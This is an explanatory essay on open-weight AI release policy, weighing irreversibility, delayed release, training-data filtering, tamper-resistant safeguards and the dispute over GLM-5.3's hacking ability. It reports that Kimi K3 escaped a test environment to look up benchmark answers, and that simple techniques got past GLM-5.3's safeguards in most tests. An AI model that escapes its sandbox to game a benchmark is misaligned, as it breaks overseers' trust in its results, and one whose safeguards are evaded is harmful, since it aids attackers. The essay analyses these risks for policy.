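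These powers have limits. Anthropic acted after the group had succeeded in a few of its break-ins, and closing an account doesn't return stolen files. Banned users can open new accounts, and a thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model outside the developer's control.

Once people have copied the weights, the developer permanently loses all these options, as AISI points out. The copies run on private machines, where the developer can't see requests or close accounts. A new filter protects only the developer's own service. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards built into the model. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

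In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then other people had copied the files, which they soon posted elsewhere. Moonshot had a similar problem in August 2026, when its model Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had published the weights in July, so it could correct the behaviour only in later versions.

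The size of the largest models gives hosting companies a little control over how they are used after release. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 3,000 gigabytes at one byte each, far too much for a laptop. Most people who want such a model have to rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor requests and close accounts. This may stop some opportunists, but it won't stop a state agency with its own machines, and it protects less as computers improve and smaller models catch up.

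### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 economics paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, analyzes an irreversible decision, whether to develop a wild area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. If the owners wait a year, they can still build, with better information, but if they build now, they lose that choice. The paper shows that losing the choice is a cost of building, even for somebody who doesn't mind taking risks.

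Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). He showed that people choose the irreversible option too often when they plan as if the average outcome were certain.

In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of being harmless, in which case its release is worth 10 in each of two periods, and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 150. If the developer waits one period, it learns whether the model is harmless.

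| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 | −150 | 3 |
| Wait one period, then publish only if harmless | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now in a form that the developer can recall | 20 | −15 | 16.5 |

Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3. Never publishing is worth nothing, so a developer that compared only those two options would publish. Waiting gives up a period of benefit but avoids the whole loss, and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The third row assumes that recall caps the loss at 15, in which case waiting would be worth 7.5 less than releasing immediately. A developer could therefore be justified in releasing a closed model immediately but delaying an open release of the same model with the same risks.

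With these numbers, waiting is better than publishing at once whenever the chance of harm is above 6.25%. What the developer learns by waiting matters more than the exact chance of harm. If its tests miss some harmful models and it publishes those, waiting is worth 9 minus 15 times the share missed. Publishing at once is better if the tests miss more than 40% of harmful models.

A developer can also learn by offering the model as a closed service in the first period and publishing the weights in the second if nothing goes wrong. If the service is as useful as the weights and misuse shows up in time, this option is also worth 16.5. Moonshot and Z.ai both did something like this in 2026, with gaps of about two weeks or less, which may be too short to learn much. AISI published its full test of Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, more than a month after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights.

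### If somebody else would publish anyway

Suppose a rival is about to publish an equivalent model. The developer's decision then doesn't affect whether the loss of 150 happens, so that loss doesn't count against publishing. Publishing now is worth 18, and waiting would give up half of that. A 40% chance of such a rival is enough to make publishing now as good as waiting.

That calculation counts the harm from the rival's model but leaves out its benefits. If people could use the rival's model for the same purposes, they would get most of the same benefits from it. With a 40% chance that the rival supplies both the harm and the benefit, publishing now is worth 60% of 3 and waiting is worth 60% of 9, so waiting is still better. The argument that somebody else will publish anyway therefore works only if the developer's model offers people something that the rival's doesn't, such as a lower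 price or independence from a foreign supplier. Extra customers don't count, because they benefit only the developer.

If the rival is six months away, publishing now brings the harm forward by six months and gives defenders that much less time. Commey's model similarly allowed for attackers who would eventually find a substitute. If every developer expects the others to publish, they may all publish something that none would have published alone.

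### Filtering the training data

Any remedy built into an open-weight model has to be in place before release. One option is to leave dangerous information out of the training data, so that the model contains less of it for anyone to extract later.

Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit flaws had risen steadily as training went on. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks, then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, each model had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin gives scores for two other open models:

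| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but they reversed only about a sixth of the gain since Kimi K3. The model, which anyone can now download, is still very good at hacking.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Reuters, 2026). On its own test it met this aim, because the cuts left the model slightly behind an open rival. Moonshot also says the model is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, that open models help people check old software nobody else reviews, and that cyber abilities should spread gradually.

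This principle doesn't account for safeguards, which the best closed models have and the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro lacks. Anthropic gave only approved defenders access to Claude Mythos 5's full hacking ability, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well in AISI's tests. A release can therefore be less capable than the best model and still give anonymous users far more capability than they could get before.

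Filtering has worked much better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the data they used to train small models from scratch. The filtered models knew little about the subject and were about as good as unfiltered ones at everything else. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing knowledge, the filtering withstood up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on related text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the initial training had withstood.

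This is probably the most encouraging result on safeguards for open models, but the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and someone with enough money could keep training them. Filtered models could also use the missing information if a user included it in the question.

Method partly explains the difference between the two cases. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all the data from the start, whereas Moonshot built on Kimi K3, which had already learned from earlier data. The subject probably matters too. Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts, which a developer can leave out. Finding flaws in programs depends on understanding them, and a model that understands programs well enough to write and repair them will also understand many of their weaknesses.

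If attack and defence use the same skill, as supporters of the defensive symmetry argument say, then filtering can't take much from attackers without taking something from defenders. Filtering is most useful where the symmetry is weak, because a developer can then remove the help for attackers with little loss to anyone else.

### Safeguards meant to resist modification

Other researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards hard to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes a way to train models so that their refusals and gaps in knowledge survive further training, and reports that these held up against many attempts to reverse them. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-examined such methods and found that small changes in how the tests were run could make the protection fail. Other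 people may therefore break a safeguard that its makers could not, and the makers can't repair it once the model is released.

Since safeguards may fail, a developer can test what a model could do without them. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Eric Wallace and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version was weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below its threshold for high risk. They thought the version might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

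A test like this is a good use of a waiting period because it measures what a hostile user might end up with, but only as far as the developer's staff could get at the time. People keep finding better ways to use a model for years after release, so the danger can grow even though the weights never change.

Governments that want to control open models have to act before release, such as through the mandatory tests that Amodei proposed. Reuters reported that draft Chinese export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict tools that help find flaws. The draft was open for comment in October.

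### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it described as close to Anthropic's best in cyber defence, but it held back the weights for about two weeks. During the delay, KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported, only selected partners and verified users would get the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

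Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring can protect Z.ai's own service, but only the training comes with the weights, so anyone who downloads a copy can run it without the other safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

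Two weeks is also very little time to repair software. At the rate open-source maintainers had patched the flaws Anthropic reported to them, they would finish about 4% of repairs in that time.

On 29 September Anthropic published a warning, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Claude Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked on the Claude models that had safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but that defenders could benefit too.

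Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others have confirmed its main point about the model's ability. CAISI had already found on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In October the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it slightly further behind the closed models than Anthropic's comparison suggests.

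Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly failed to follow instructions in separate tests. A developer can correct a fault like that in its own service, but not in copies that people have already downloaded.

The figures for bypassing the safeguards are less important than they look, because they measure only how easily unskilled people could misuse the model on the day of its release. Stronger refusals would have stopped some of them, but not anyone able to modify the weights.

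Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, replied on 6 October. According to Blanco's summary, his main point was that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release, which he thought weakened the case for banning open models. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a sudden wave of destructive attacks would have been hard to miss, but it is weak evidence about smaller harms. Victims often take months to find an intruder, and when a model runs on private machines, there may be no record of which model the attacker used. Anthropic could describe the September 2025 campaign in detail because the attackers were using its service.

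By the end of the month, Lambert (2026) had published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, which describes a run of critical flaws that people had begun to call "Black October" and treats it as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to become real. He also thought that more people and money were going into repairs, and took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. The flaws are weak evidence about GLM-5.3's role, since defenders using closed models were also finding very many flaws.

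The dispute also renewed the argument between Amodei and Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from becoming massively concentrated (Newsroom America, 2026).

### Power that may be hard to take back

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning favours waiting because a developer that keeps its weights this year can still publish them next year. But if every developer waits, a few companies may become hard to displace. Hospitals, schools and government offices could rebuild their work around one provider's service until leaving became too expensive. The provider could then raise its prices, change the model or refuse to serve them.

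A developer that can recall a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because many of them complained. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. AISI calls the risk of misuse irreversible, but it also lists among the benefits of open weights that providers can't change or retire a model people already use.

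In the worked example, waiting is worth 6 more than publishing now. If waiting also carries a 5% chance of a lasting monopoly that would cost society 120, the expected cost is 6 and the advantage disappears. Robert Pindyck (2000) described the same conflict in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Irreversible damage is a reason to cut pollution early, but the unrecoverable cost of a cleaner factory is a reason to wait. When both choices have irreversible costs, the value of keeping options open doesn't by itself favour either.

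Concentrated power doesn't fit the strict definition of an irreversible harm. American courts broke up Standard Oil in 1911, and the telephone company AT&T had been broken up by 1984. But both had dominated their industries for decades, and neither had a technology that could help it influence the officials deciding its case. A company or government with far better AI than anyone else might have one. A closed model could also be published later, but only in principle, because the decision would belong to the people who gain most from keeping it closed.

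Preventing dependence on closed providers may not require publishing the most capable models. Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, usually cost less and run on the user's own machines. They are good enough for most hospitals and schools, and they limit what closed providers can charge. If open releases stayed a few months behind, as Moonshot proposes, society would keep much of this protection and defenders would get some warning. That delay would help much less against a pathogen, because vaccines take far longer to reach people. For biology, leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the model makes more sense than delaying the model's release.

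Open weights don't fully remove dependence on AI companies. People can keep the copy they have for as long as they like, but they rely on some company to train the next model, and that company can decide not to publish it.
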